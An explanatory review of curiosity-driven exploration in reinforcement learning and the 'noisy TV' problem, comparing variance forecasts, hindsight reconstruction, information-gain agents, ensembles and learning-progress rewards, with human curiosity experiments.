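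The weight η is usually 1 or 2. If the agent correctly forecasts a variance of 0.25 for the fair coin, its average reward per flip is zero with η = 1 and −0.25 with η = 2.

The network learns the variance by minimising

squared error / variance + λ · log(variance)

The first term penalises a forecast variance that is too small, and the second stops the network from forecasting a huge variance everywhere. For a given average squared error, the total is lowest when the variance equals that error divided by λ, so with λ = 1 the forecast variance should match the noise variance exactly.

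AMA did far better than the other methods in Mario and Space Invaders when the television was present. In MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms seen from above, the television was an otherwise useless action that scrambled about half of the agent's next observation. AMA explored almost as well with this distraction as without it, but the result depended heavily on λ. In one set of runs with λ = 0.1, the agent visited 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With λ = 1, which should have been exactly right, it visited 85 without the television and 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which made the network less likely to predict uncertainty.

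AMA therefore needs a correct forecast of the noise, which the researchers say is not guaranteed, especially in unfamiliar places. If the forecast is too low, noise keeps earning reward. An agent that learned the coin's average but not its variance would still receive a reward of 0.25 per flip. If the forecast is too high, the agent ignores something it could have learned.

The variance output also cannot distinguish noise from a fault in the model. When the model that holds only one probability predicts the alternating coin, its squared error is always 0.25. The network can learn to forecast that error and subtract it, which leaves a reward of zero. It is an improvement that the crude model no longer earns extra reward, but the agent now treats a perfectly regular coin as random and has no incentive to find the rule.

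The Atari game Bank Heist contains a natural trap. The player drives a getaway car around a maze, and the banks move to random positions whenever the car leaves and returns. An ICM agent learned to leave and return repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. Adding AMA's variance forecast to ICM prevented this. In an earlier version of the paper, Mavor-Parker and colleagues report that the trapped agent covered less of the maze but its score rose, because banks sometimes reappeared directly on top of the car. The score was therefore a misleading measure of exploration.

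### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues avoid forecasting the amount of noise. They illustrate their approach with a bet on a die. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but if they know the rules, they can fully explain it afterwards by inferring that the die landed on a number from one to five. Someone who did not know the rules could not make that inference and would have something to learn from another bet.

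Their method, Curiosity in Hindsight, adds a variable z that stands for whatever chance contributed to the outcome. One network, the generator, sees the starting state, the action and the result, and produces z. Another, the reconstructor, receives the starting state, the action and z, and tries to reproduce the result. The reward has two parts:

r = (1/λ) · reconstruction error + dependence of z on the state and action

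λ sets the balance between the parts, and mutual information measures the dependence. Training adjusts both networks to reduce r, while the policy moves the agent toward places where r is still large.

Both parts are necessary. With only the reconstruction error, the generator could copy the result into z. The reconstructor could then reconstruct every result without learning anything, and the agent would have no reason to explore. The dependence term penalises this. For the lamp with the two-way switch, if z records whether the lamp is on, it also reveals which button the agent pressed, and the penalty is one bit when both buttons are equally likely. The networks can avoid the penalty by leaving the lamp out of z, but then the reconstructor has to learn how the buttons work. Until it does, its errors reward the agent for trying them.

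If each button press flips a coin, z can record which side lands up without revealing anything about the button. The reconstructor then reproduces the result exactly, so both parts of the reward are zero and the coin no longer attracts the agent.

Jarrett and colleagues added this method to BYOL-Explore, an earlier prediction-error agent that predicts learned features of future images. They compared the modified agent with the original and with RND in a small maze where the agent had to get past four moving blocks.

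- With no noise, all three agents explored the whole maze.
- When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore got little further than the first two, while RND and the hindsight agent explored everything.
- When random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, BYOL-Explore and RND did worse. The hindsight agent took slightly longer but did just as well in the end.
- When the agent could trigger the pixels by choosing to do nothing, BYOL-Explore did so endlessly and RND suffered badly. The hindsight agent explored as well as it had without noise.

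In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no game score, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so the protection didn't hurt performance there. The hindsight agent also scored much higher in Bank Heist, but the misleading scores that Mavor-Parker and colleagues found make that result hard to interpret. Across the ten hardest Atari games for exploration, it usually did better, though with only one run per game.

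Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero everywhere the agent goes once the networks reach their best settings, even if the world is random. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the world correctly. A reconstructor that is too crude, or that fails to learn, will keep making errors and rewarding the agent for them.

The method also trains another network to estimate how much z depends on the state and action, by learning to distinguish the z for a given state and action from others drawn at random. Even when this network is fully trained, its estimate becomes exact only as the number of comparisons approaches infinity, and with fewer comparisons it tends to be too low. If the network misses a dependence, the generator can put predictable information into z without a penalty. The reconstructor can then use z to reconstruct outcomes it has not learned to predict,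 and the agent loses its reward for investigating them.

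## Does rewarding information gain remove the pull of noise?

In the world of four boxes, an agent rewarded for information gain ignored the fair coin. But that agent kept exact probabilities and knew from the start that the coin was fair. A real agent has to learn which parts of its world are random, usually with a neural network that approximates the probabilities.

### Three knowledge-seeking agents

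Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher to set its tasks, because its only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability ν(e) to every possible observation e, and has a weight w_ν, which is how likely the agent thinks it is. The agent's own forecast is the weighted average:

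ξ(e) = Σ w_ν · ν(e), summed over ν

After observing e, the agent multiplies each weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), so hypotheses that predicted the observation well gain weight.

Aslanides and colleagues compare three agents of this kind, which differ only in their reward for an observation.

- The Square agent receives −ξ(e).
- The Shannon agent receives −log ξ(e), which is the surprisal.
- The KL agent receives the entropy of its weights before the observation minus their entropy afterwards, which is the entropy version of information gain.

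The Square and Shannon agents both prefer improbable observations, but their rewards for them differ in size. The Shannon agent receives one bit for an observation with probability 1/2 and about ten bits for one with probability 1/1,000. The Square agent receives −0.5 and −0.001 for the same observations, and its reward can never exceed zero.

In a deterministic world, all three rewards encourage learning. Each hypothesis then gives every observation a probability of 0 or 1, so an observation can surprise the agent only by refuting some of its hypotheses. Suppose an agent has eight equally likely hypotheses, four of which predict a red light behind a door. It opens the door and sees red. It had given red a probability of 1/2, so the surprisal is one bit. Four hypotheses remain, so the entropy of its weights has fallen from three bits to two, which is also a reward of one bit.

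More generally, expected surprisal is expected noise plus expected information gain. Here the noise is zero, so the Shannon and KL agents expect the same reward from every action. The Square agent agrees with them about whether anything remains to be learned, but may choose a different place to look first. Suppose one door would split ten equally likely hypotheses into two groups of five, while another would split them into groups of seven, one, one and one. The Shannon and KL agents prefer the uneven split because its expected information gain is 1.36 bits, compared with 1 bit for the even split. The Square agent prefers the even split because its expected reward is −0.50, compared with −0.52 for the uneven one.

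For a fair coin, every hypothesis and the agent's forecast give heads a probability of 1/2, so ν(e)/ξ(e) equals 1 and no weight changes. The KL agent therefore gets no reward. The Shannon agent gets one bit per flip, and the Square agent gets −0.5 per flip, which is better than the −1 it gets for anything it can predict with certainty.

Noise with more possible outcomes is even more attractive. A screen that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random gives the Shannon agent ten bits per look. If the agent is searching a maze of 100 tiles for a hidden object, finding the object is worth at most 6.6 bits, so one look at the screen is worth more than the whole search. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau conceded that the 2011 agent could get addicted to noise and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

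### What the theorems cover

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the KL agent to fix this. In their main case, the agent's hypotheses include every world that a computer program could generate, including random ones, with more weight on worlds with shorter programs. They show that this agent does not count noise as information, avoids inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. By contrast, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that an ordinary reward-seeking Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy but generally does not learn what other actions would have led to.

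The result about traps depends on rewarding the gain in knowledge. An agent rewarded only for predicting its own future could jump into a pit where it would see the same thing whatever it did. Orseau says in the interview that the KL agent gives no value to such a jump. If the agent has three bits left to learn about the world outside, it will never learn them in the pit, and it will learn nothing from the pit itself. Orseau also argues that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating the environment, as it can with ordinary reward.

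No one can build this agent exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that near-optimal versions are "limit computable", which means a program could keep revising its choice of action until it settled on a good one, but could not detect when it had settled.

They also give an example in which badly scaled forecasts mislead the Shannon agent. In their setting, a world may end, so the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than 1. Suppose one action yields an observation only 10% of the time, but that observation reveals which of two hypotheses is true. Another action yields an observation half of the time, but always the same one. Without rescaling, the agent values the informative action at 0.43 bits and the useless one at 0.5 bits, so it chooses the useless one. If the designer rescales the forecasts to add up to 1, the values become 1 bit and 0 bits, and the agent chooses the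 informative action.

### Three agents in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues ran their maze experiments, described earlier, on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, the agents could see only which neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time, and the agents could tell it from an empty tile only by its rewards. They planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures.

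*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the thesis behind these experiments, gives the share of the maze each agent had visited after 200 steps. The table shows the average and standard deviation over 50 runs.

| Agent | Knows the layout but not where the dispenser is | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 77% ± 21 | 99% ± 1 |
| Square | 66% ± 27 | 87% ± 8 |
| Shannon | 66% ± 30 | 73% ± 10 |

The dispenser was the only source of randomness, so an agent that knew the layout had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. The Square and Shannon agents then stayed to watch the irregular payouts. The KL agent had no reason to prefer any action, so it wandered at random and covered some new tiles by chance. Aslanides attributes at least part of its lead to this wandering, so the first column overstates the benefit of its curiosity.

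The second column is a better test, because an agent that has found the dispenser still has other tiles to learn about. But the planning method still put the Shannon agent at a disadvantage. The planner requires an upper bound on reward, and surprisal has none, so Aslanides had to choose one arbitrarily. The Square agent's reward is bounded, so the fairest comparison is between the Square and KL agents, which are 12 points apart.

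As in Bank Heist, the score was a poor measure of exploration. The Square and Shannon agents collected more than a Bayesian agent that tried to maximise payouts, because they were watching the only tile that paid out. Aslanides could not explain why the payout-seeking agent did so badly.

In a demonstration called "Hooked on Noise", Aslanides placed a tile that produced random observations next to the agent's starting position. The tile had so many possible observations that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the KL agent explored normally.

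Aslanides explains that watching the tile did not change the KL agent's beliefs. This can only be true if all its hypotheses already agreed on how the tile behaved. The agent therefore did not have to learn that the tile was random, which is the hard part for an agent that doesn't already know it.

### From beliefs to ensembles

The KL agent needs much more computation as its list of hypotheses grows. In Aslanides's program, the computation required for planning rose with the square of the number of hypotheses. Even a 6-by-6 grid in which each tile is either empty or a wall has about 70 billion possible layouts. For a neural network, every possible setting of its weights is a separate hypothesis, so the agent cannot list them all.

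*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* credits Houthooft and colleagues with the first practical reward of this kind for neural networks, in their 2016 method VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration). VIME's world model is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. After each step, the network updates this distribution, and the reward is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Computing the exact update would take too long, so VIME uses variational inference, which looks for the closest match within a simpler family of distributions.

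VIME has two practical drawbacks. It must update its model of the environment after every step, which is slow for a large network. It also can't calculate the reward for a step until the agent has taken it, but an agent that plans ahead needs to estimate beforehand where it is likely to learn something.

Ensembles avoid both problems. The designer trains several separate networks and treats each one as an equally likely hypothesis. The expected information gain of an action is then

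reward = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the individual forecasts

This measures ensemble disagreement. If two networks both forecast heads at 50%, each forecast has one bit of entropy and the reward is zero. If one network is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails, the average forecast is still 50%, but the individual forecasts have no entropy, so the reward is one bit. An agent that used only the average forecast could not tell these cases apart.

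Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed a simpler version in 2019, which rewards the variance between the networks' predictions. MAX (Shyam and colleagues, 2019) and Plan2Explore (Sekar and colleagues, 2020) use disagreement to plan. The world model simulates sequences of actions, and the agent learns a policy that leads to high disagreement in these simulations. The agent can therefore head for an informative place several steps away without first reaching it by chance. Plan2Explore is designed for agents that see images, and its ensemble predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of the pixels.

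### Variance is not quite information

*EUBRL* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning, treats variance and information gain as two cases of one formula, which compares the average forecast with the individual forecasts. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) notes that the two are proportional in certain settings, and so uses variance to guide an agent's exploration.

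A flickering lamp shows when this works. Suppose an agent wants to know the lamp's average brightness. If its uncertainty about that average has variance v and the flicker has variance σ², the expected information gain from one reading is

½ · log₂(1 + v/σ²)

When v is small compared with σ², the information gain is roughly proportional to v, by a factor that depends on how noisy the lamp is. With v = 0.1, a reading gives 0.07 bits if the flicker has a variance of 1, and 1.7 bits if it has a variance of 0.01. A variance reward is the same for both lamps, although a reading of the steadier one gives the agent about 25 times as much information. The variance reward fades on noise, but until then it overvalues noisy places.

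Variance can also miss a disagreement. Suppose one network predicts a pixel will be grey, while another predicts it will be black or white with equal probability. Both predict the same average brightness, so the variance between their predictions is zero. But one look will reveal which network is right, so the full formula gives one bit.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses an ensemble of models that fits a curve to show how total uncertainty differs from disagreement among the models. When the noise was equally strong everywhere, both measures were high in similar regions. When the noise was stronger in the middle, total uncertainty rose there despite plenty of data, while disagreement stayed low there and was high where data were scarce. No agent chose where to collect data, so the example tests disagreement as a measure but not the behavior it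 would produce as a reward.

### Why an ensemble stops disagreeing about noise

Training with squared error pushes every network toward the average outcome, which is 0.5 for the fair coin. If each network in the ensemble has seen its own n flips and predicts the fraction that landed heads, the expected variance between networks is 0.25/n, while the expected squared error on a new flip is 0.25 + 0.25/n.

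| Flips seen by each member | Squared error on the next flip | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.25025 | 0.00025 |

Over the first 1,000 rows of the full table, the prediction-error reward totals about 252 and the disagreement reward about 1.9.

After one flip each, about half of the members predict heads and the rest predict tails. This high disagreement is reasonable because one flip cannot distinguish a fair coin from a two-headed one. Some early interest in noise is therefore part of learning that it is noise.

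This early interest can still take up a lot of the agent's time. A screen with 10,000 independent black-or-white pixels has 10,000 averages to learn. If the reward adds up the disagreement over all the pixels, it is still 25 per frame after 100 frames, which may be much more than the agent would get in a quiet room with one small thing to discover.

Neural networks may also take longer to agree than this calculation suggests. A large network trained on few examples can fit the noise in them, and different networks in the ensemble may fit it differently. If the networks also receive the current noisy frame as input, every frame is new, and they may keep disagreeing until they learn to ignore the noise.

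Networks with the same design and similar data can also make the same mistake about a place the agent has never visited, and a reward for disagreement then gives the agent no reason to go there. The size of the ensemble limits the reward too. With five members, the information-gain formula can never give more than log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, however much there is to learn.

The proof that information gain fades to zero says little about how soon this happens. For one type of Bayesian model and a suitably smooth world, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a rate of

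n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the function is. With d = 2 and α = 1, halving this quantity takes 16 times as much data. With d = 10, it takes 4,096 times as much. The paper notes that an agent that chooses its data well may do better. Its proof also assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere, whereas a television makes one place much noisier than the rest.

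### Who decides what is noise?

A more basic objection is that an agent can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty only relative to the hypotheses it considers and the weights it gives them. If its hypotheses are wrong, it may dismiss a learnable pattern as noise or try to learn something random.

The alternating coin shows how a pattern can look like noise. If every hypothesis gives the coin a fixed probability of heads, then after ten heads and ten tails in strict alternation, the agent expects to gain only 0.032 bits of information from the next flip, the same as it would after ten heads and ten tails from a fair coin. In an ensemble of models that make the same assumption, the predictions all settle on 50% and no longer differ. As with AMA, the agent then has no incentive to discover that the coin alternates.

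Now suppose the agent gives 99% probability to a fair coin and 1% to strict alternation starting with heads. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds of alternation, so its probability reaches 56% after seven such flips and more than 99% after 14. The extra hypothesis lets the agent learn a pattern it would otherwise treat as noise. But before the first flip, the agent expects to gain only 0.08 bits in total from finding out which hypothesis is true, so it might go elsewhere and never see the pattern.

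The opposite mistake, believing that nothing in the world is random, can also trap an agent. Such an agent would think that the results of a fair coin follow a fixed list written in advance. If it considers all possible lists equally likely, each flip rules out half of those that remain, so the agent gains one bit of information per flip forever.

Another agent, which knows that the coin is fair, gains nothing. Both agents always forecast heads at 50%, so their surprisal is identical and no sequence of flips could show that one forecasts better. They differ only in how they interpret the flips, yet the agent with the mistaken belief earns more. Rewarding information gain therefore does not by itself stop a bad model from producing endless reward. The proof that the reward fades does not apply here, because the mistaken agent's beliefs rule out the truth.

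A designer can cause similar trouble by choosing the wrong thing for the agent to gain information about, as in Belikov's example of the die. Belikov calls this problem "camping on a toy".

Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, instead reward the mutual information between the agent's current state and action, taken together, and its next state. This reward is high when the agent's experience is varied but predictable. One of their examples has two states. In one, the agent can reliably choose to stay or leave. In the other, its next state is random whatever it does. The best policy is to stay in the reliable state three times out of four.

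This policy keeps the agent in the random state for a third of the time. Still and Precup regard these visits as desirable, because an agent that always stayed in the reliable state would leave part of its world unexplored. But the reward does not measure learning, so the agent earns about 0.58 bits per step forever, even though it already knows how the world works.

One reply to the objection is to have the agent consider a very wide range of hypotheses and favor simple ones, as the agent of Orseau and colleagues does. A short program can describe a fair coin, but a program that prints a particular list of 1,000 patternless flips has to be about 1,000 bits long. So the fair coin starts with far more weight than any such list, and the agent soon treats the flips as noise. This answers the objection for the ideal agent, whose hypotheses include every computable world. The theorem does not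 apply to a neural network, because it covers a narrower range of hypotheses and which ones it favors depends on its design and training.

Another reply is that mistaking noise for a pattern is the worse error, because the agent may never leave the noise, whereas an agent that mistakes a pattern for noise misses something it could have learned but can still explore elsewhere. A designer who mainly wants to avoid the television should therefore make sure that the world model can represent randomness, including randomness that is stronger in some places than in others. The drawback is that the agent may give up too early on patterns that are hard to find.

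## Can learning progress be measured without rewarding noise?

An agent can check whether it is learning without keeping a list of hypotheses, by recording its prediction errors and seeing whether they fall. Mavor-Parker and colleagues call a reward for falling errors the first proposed solution to the noisy TV problem. Since 1991, researchers have published several versions of this reward that differ mainly in which predictions the agent compares.

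### Rewarding the improvement

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber gave the agent a second learner, called the confidence module, which predicts how wrong the world model will be.

1. The agent acts, usually choosing the action with the highest expected reward but sometimes a random one.
2. The world model predicts the result, and training adjusts it once the result is known.
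3. Training also adjusts the confidence module's estimate of the world model's error in that situation.
4. The agent receives the fall in this estimate as its reward:

r = estimated error before the adjustment − estimated error after it

If the estimated error rises, the reward is negative. With a fair coin, the estimate drifts up and down by chance, and these changes cancel out. The agent can still earn a one-time reward if the confidence module's initial estimate is too high. If the estimated squared error starts at 1 and later settles at 0.25, the agent collects 0.75 in total, even if its forecast of the coin hasn't improved.

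Schmidhuber also suggested an alternative in which another module learns the average change that training makes to the world model's output, and the reward is the size of that average. Once the forecast for the fair coin is 0.5, heads raise it and tails lower it by equal amounts, so the average change and the reward are both zero. If the module averaged the sizes of the changes instead, they would not cancel, and the agent would keep earning reward from the coin.

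Schmidhuber tested the first version in a world of 100 states that responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent concentrated on states where its model could improve. But he compared this version only with random exploration, so the experiment doesn't show how much better it is to reward improvement than to reward error.

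### Comparing like with like

A simpler measure of progress is the agent's average error a little while ago minus its average error now. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, explain why this fails for a robot that can do several things. If the robot turns from the fair coin to the lamp that is always on, its surprisal falls from one bit to zero. The measure counts this as fast learning, although the robot has only switched to something easier. They warn that a robot rewarded this way will concentrate on switching between activities rather than on the activities themselves.

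Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within the same kind of situation. The robot has to work out these kinds for itself.

1. The robot stores every experience as a list of numbers that describes its sensors, its action and the result. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, the program splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the results within each half as similar as possible.
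3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The program records each error when the robot acts, before the predictor has learned from the result.
4. The progress in a region is the fall in its average error. The program typically averages about 25 errors and compares this with the same average 15 visits earlier.

The robot then chooses the action that should lead to the most progress. In the main experiment, a physical robot sat on a baby's play mat with objects it could, for example, bite or bash. It began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, also describes this method on a real robot.

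The method works only as well as its regions separate one activity from another. Before the first split, all activities share one region, so a switch to an easier activity still looks like progress.

Chance also affects the averages. The predictors in these experiments copied the result of the most similar earlier experience. For a fair coin, this prediction is wrong half the time, and the measured progress would typically be about 0.1 above or below zero. Positive and negative readings are equally likely, so the coin may attract the robot briefly but gives it no lasting incentive to stay.

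### The same flip or the next one

Oudeyer and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's formula as comparing the error in a situation just before and just after the agent experiences it. They also object to this comparison, arguing that chance too easily distorts a single experience and that the comparison doesn't work for a learner that memorises each example at once. Schmidhuber's confidence module reduces the problem by averaging over visits. The problem is worse when the agent tests the world model directly on the example it has just learned from.

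The coin of unknown bias shows why. After a first flip of heads, the agent's forecast of heads rose from 1/2 to 2/3, which improved its prediction of that same flip by 0.415 bits and, by its own estimate, its prediction of the next flip by 0.082 bits. But if the coin is in fact fair, the agent will do worse on the next flip. Heads and tails are still equally likely, so its expected surprisal is now

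½ · log₂(3/2) + ½ · log₂(3) = 1.085 bits

The expected error was one bit before the flip, so it has risen by 0.085 bits. The agent's first forecast happened to be exactly right, and the flip made its next forecast less accurate.

The table compares progress on the flip the agent has just seen with its true expected progress on later flips, in bits.

| What happens | Progress on the same flip | Progress on later flips |
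|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, first flip lands heads | 0.415 | −0.085 |
| Fair coin, heads after ten heads and ten tails | 0.061 | −0.001 |
| Coin that lands heads nine times in ten, first flip lands heads | 0.415 | 0.315 |

In the first and last rows, the agent sees the same flip and makes the same change to its forecast. The change improves the forecast for the biased coin but only fits noise for the fair one. Progress measured on that flip is 0.415 bits in both cases, so a reward based on it doesn't show whether the agent has learned anything useful.

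For this agent, the false reward per flip shrinks as data accumulate, because each new flip changes the forecast less, but the total keeps growing. If the first 20 flips of the fair coin include ten heads, in any order, the total reward is 3.46 bits. The forecast is then back at 1/2, where it started, so the agent's total progress at predicting later flips is exactly zero. After 1,000 balanced flips, the false total is about nine bits, and each further doubling of the number of flips adds roughly one more.

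The false reward never shrinks if the learner keeps giving new examples the same weight, as a neural network may do when it trains with a constant step size. Suppose heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the agent's forecast moves a tenth of the way toward each result. Its reward, the drop in squared error on the flip it has just seen, then averages 0.05 per flip. If the forecast moves all the way, so that the agent always expects the last result again, the average reward is 0.5 per flip. The second agent has a much worse model of the coin but gets ten times the reward. So if an agent tests itself on the data it has just trained on, a reward for improvement can favor bad modelling as strongly as a reward for error does.

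### Leaving one observation out

Leave-one-out cross-validation is a standard way to avoid this problem. Statisticians remove one observation, fit the model to the rest, and test it on the one they removed. They repeat this for each observation and average the errors.

Two flips of a fair coin show the effect. If they match, a model that has seen only one of them gives the other a probability of 2/3, for a surprisal of 0.585 bits. If they differ, the probability is 1/3 and the surprisal is 1.585 bits. These cases are equally likely, so the average is 1.085 bits, which is the true expected error of an agent that has seen one flip, and the false improvement of 0.415 bits disappears.

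In 2012, Lopes, Lang and colleagues, in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, used this to measure the progress an agent had made from its last k tries of an action in a given state:

progress = cross-validated error without the last k results − cross-validated error with all of them

They set k to 10 in their experiments. Each error includes the entropy of the outcome, which the agent doesn't know, so they subtract one error from another to cancel it out. They prove that for an agent that forecasts by counting outcomes in an unchanging world, expected progress shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of tries. Ten times as many tries therefore leave about a hundredth of the reward.

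Lopes and colleagues built this measure into two existing exploration methods. R-MAX gives the agent the maximum reward for any action it has tried fewer than a set number of times. The number needed to guarantee good results can exceed a million, even in a world of ten states and five actions. The other method, the Bayesian exploration bonus (BEB), adds a reward that shrinks each time the agent tries an action. In the new versions, the agent explores an action for as long as its measured progress is high, regardless of how many times it has tried that action.

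The comparison used a grid of 25 states, some with very unpredictable effects, where the agent had to find a good route to a goal. The results are averages over 20 runs.

- When R-MAX and BEB had correct information about how noisy each state was, the progress-based versions did about as well without it, but took somewhat longer.
- When that information was wrong, R-MAX and BEB failed to find the best route. They spent too long on states they already knew well and neglected others. The progress-based versions still found it.
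- When one state on the best route changed its behavior after 900 steps, only the progress-based versions explored it again and recovered.

The third result is an advantage of using errors instead of counts, because a count doesn't show whether the world has changed. All these agents also had a goal to reach, and none received a reward for prediction error, so the experiments provide little evidence of how an agent driven by progress alone would behave in front of a television.

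The full formula also rewards noise to some extent. Lopes and colleagues add a safety margin for chance variation in the progress estimate, proportional to the standard deviation of the individual errors. More data makes the average error more certain but doesn't reduce the variation in individual errors. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the surprisal is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, so the standard deviation stays near 0.95 bits however well the agent knows the coin. The margin has to be small compared with the threshold for exploring, or the agent will never treat the coin as known.

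### A current model and an older one

Cross-validation takes little computation for a model that counts outcomes, but a neural network would need retraining for each observation left out. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, describe the ideal reward as the fall in the model's error on separate test data. They point out that this is too slow to compute at every step, and that an agent in an unknown world has no such test data.

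Their substitute, γ-Progress, keeps two copies of the world model. The new copy trains normally. The old copy follows slowly, by moving a small part of the way toward the new one after each update:

old ← γ · old + (1 − γ) · new

Kim and colleagues used γ = 0.9995 throughout, which makes the old copy an average that reaches back about 2,000 updates. The reward is the old copy's error on a new observation minus the new copy's error. Earlier methods compared the current model with the one from a fixed number of updates before. This required storing every model in between, and Kim and colleagues found it impractical to store more than three.

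The order of steps in their algorithm prevents the same-flip problem. The program calculates the reward when an observation arrives, then adds the observation to the training data. Neither copy has learned from that observation yet, so fitting its noise can't raise the reward. If the old copy gives a fair coin a 1/2 chance of heads and the new copy has drifted to 2/3, the expected reward for the next flip is −0.085 bits. If the program trained the new copy before calculating the reward, the same formula would reward the agent for fitting noise.

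Kim and colleagues tested γ-Progress in a simulated 3D room. The agent stood in the center and turned to look at one quarter of the room at a time. Each quarter contained one or two balls, which stood still, moved back and forth, wandered at random, or behaved like animals or people. The lifelike balls chased each other, reached for objects, imitated each other, or played peekaboo with the agent. Each of these four behaviors had a more predictable and a less predictable version. In the "mixture" world, each quarter held a different type of ball. In the "noise" world, three quarters held random balls and one held a lifelike behavior.

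The table shows how well each agent's world model predicted test cases at the end, relative to an agent that turned at random. A score above 1 is better than random. The last column counts the cases in which the agent watched the random balls significantly more than the randomly turning agent did.

| Reward | Mixture world | Noise world | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
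| Progress since the previous update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The measure in the second row fails differently. It compares two models that are one update apart and make almost the same predictions, so the reward was usually too weak to guide the agent. In seven of the eight cases, it did not clearly favor anything. A measure of progress can therefore avoid rewarding noise just by being close to zero everywhere. To detect real learning, it has to compare models separated by enough training.

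Disagreement performed worse than the theory of ensembles suggests. Kim and colleagues report that the networks never converged on a shared prediction for the random balls. The researchers could fit only three networks in memory, so a larger ensemble might have done better. Their plotted results come from the best five of ten runs, and the agents received the positions of the balls instead of finding them in images. A television full of random pixels would be a harder test. Later methods that reward progress include Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic and the Learning Progress Monitoring of Hou and colleagues.

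### Do people follow their own progress?

Researchers often justify learning progress by pointing to human curiosity, especially in infants. In a pilot, Kim and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 adults with a camera as they watched moving robots. The adults preferred lifelike motion to random motion, much as the γ-Progress agent did, but Kim and colleagues consider the pilot too limited to show which model fits people best.

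*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analyses data from 382 people in a much larger online experiment. Participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, and learned at once whether they were right. Three of the four families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth chose its food at random. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, participants made 250 more on whichever families they liked. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all the families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

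The people told to learn spent 37% of their time on the random family, where there was nothing to learn. The others spent 23% there and 33% on the easiest family.

Ten and colleagues then tested three formulas for predicting each person's choices, using their recent success rate on each family, their recent progress, or a weighted sum of the two. The sum fitted best for 71% of the people who were told to learn and 74% of the rest. Following progress also seemed to help people avoid the random family. Among those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families they were doing badly on. The researchers sorted people into these groups by their choices, so the comparison doesn't prove that attention to progress caused the better learning.

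Ten and colleagues' measure of progress also has a flaw. It compares success in the earlier and later parts of the last 15 guesses and ignores the sign of the difference, so getting worse counts as much as getting better. Someone guessing at the random family would show average progress of about 0.14 by chance alone, while someone who had mastered a family and stopped making mistakes would show none. Ten and colleagues took the absolute value from earlier work on artificial agents, where it helps an agent notice that it has forgotten something and return to it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) also argue for it in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*. But in a reward, the absolute value stops losses from cancelling gains, so an agent can earn reward from chance variation and from relearning what it forgot.

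Two other experiments found that learning progress and novelty both influence exploration. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning faster there. Their next choice depended on how much progress they expected and how new the environment looked. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found similar results in 102 children who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The patterns in both experiments were noisy but learnable, so neither tested whether pure noise would hold anyone's attention.

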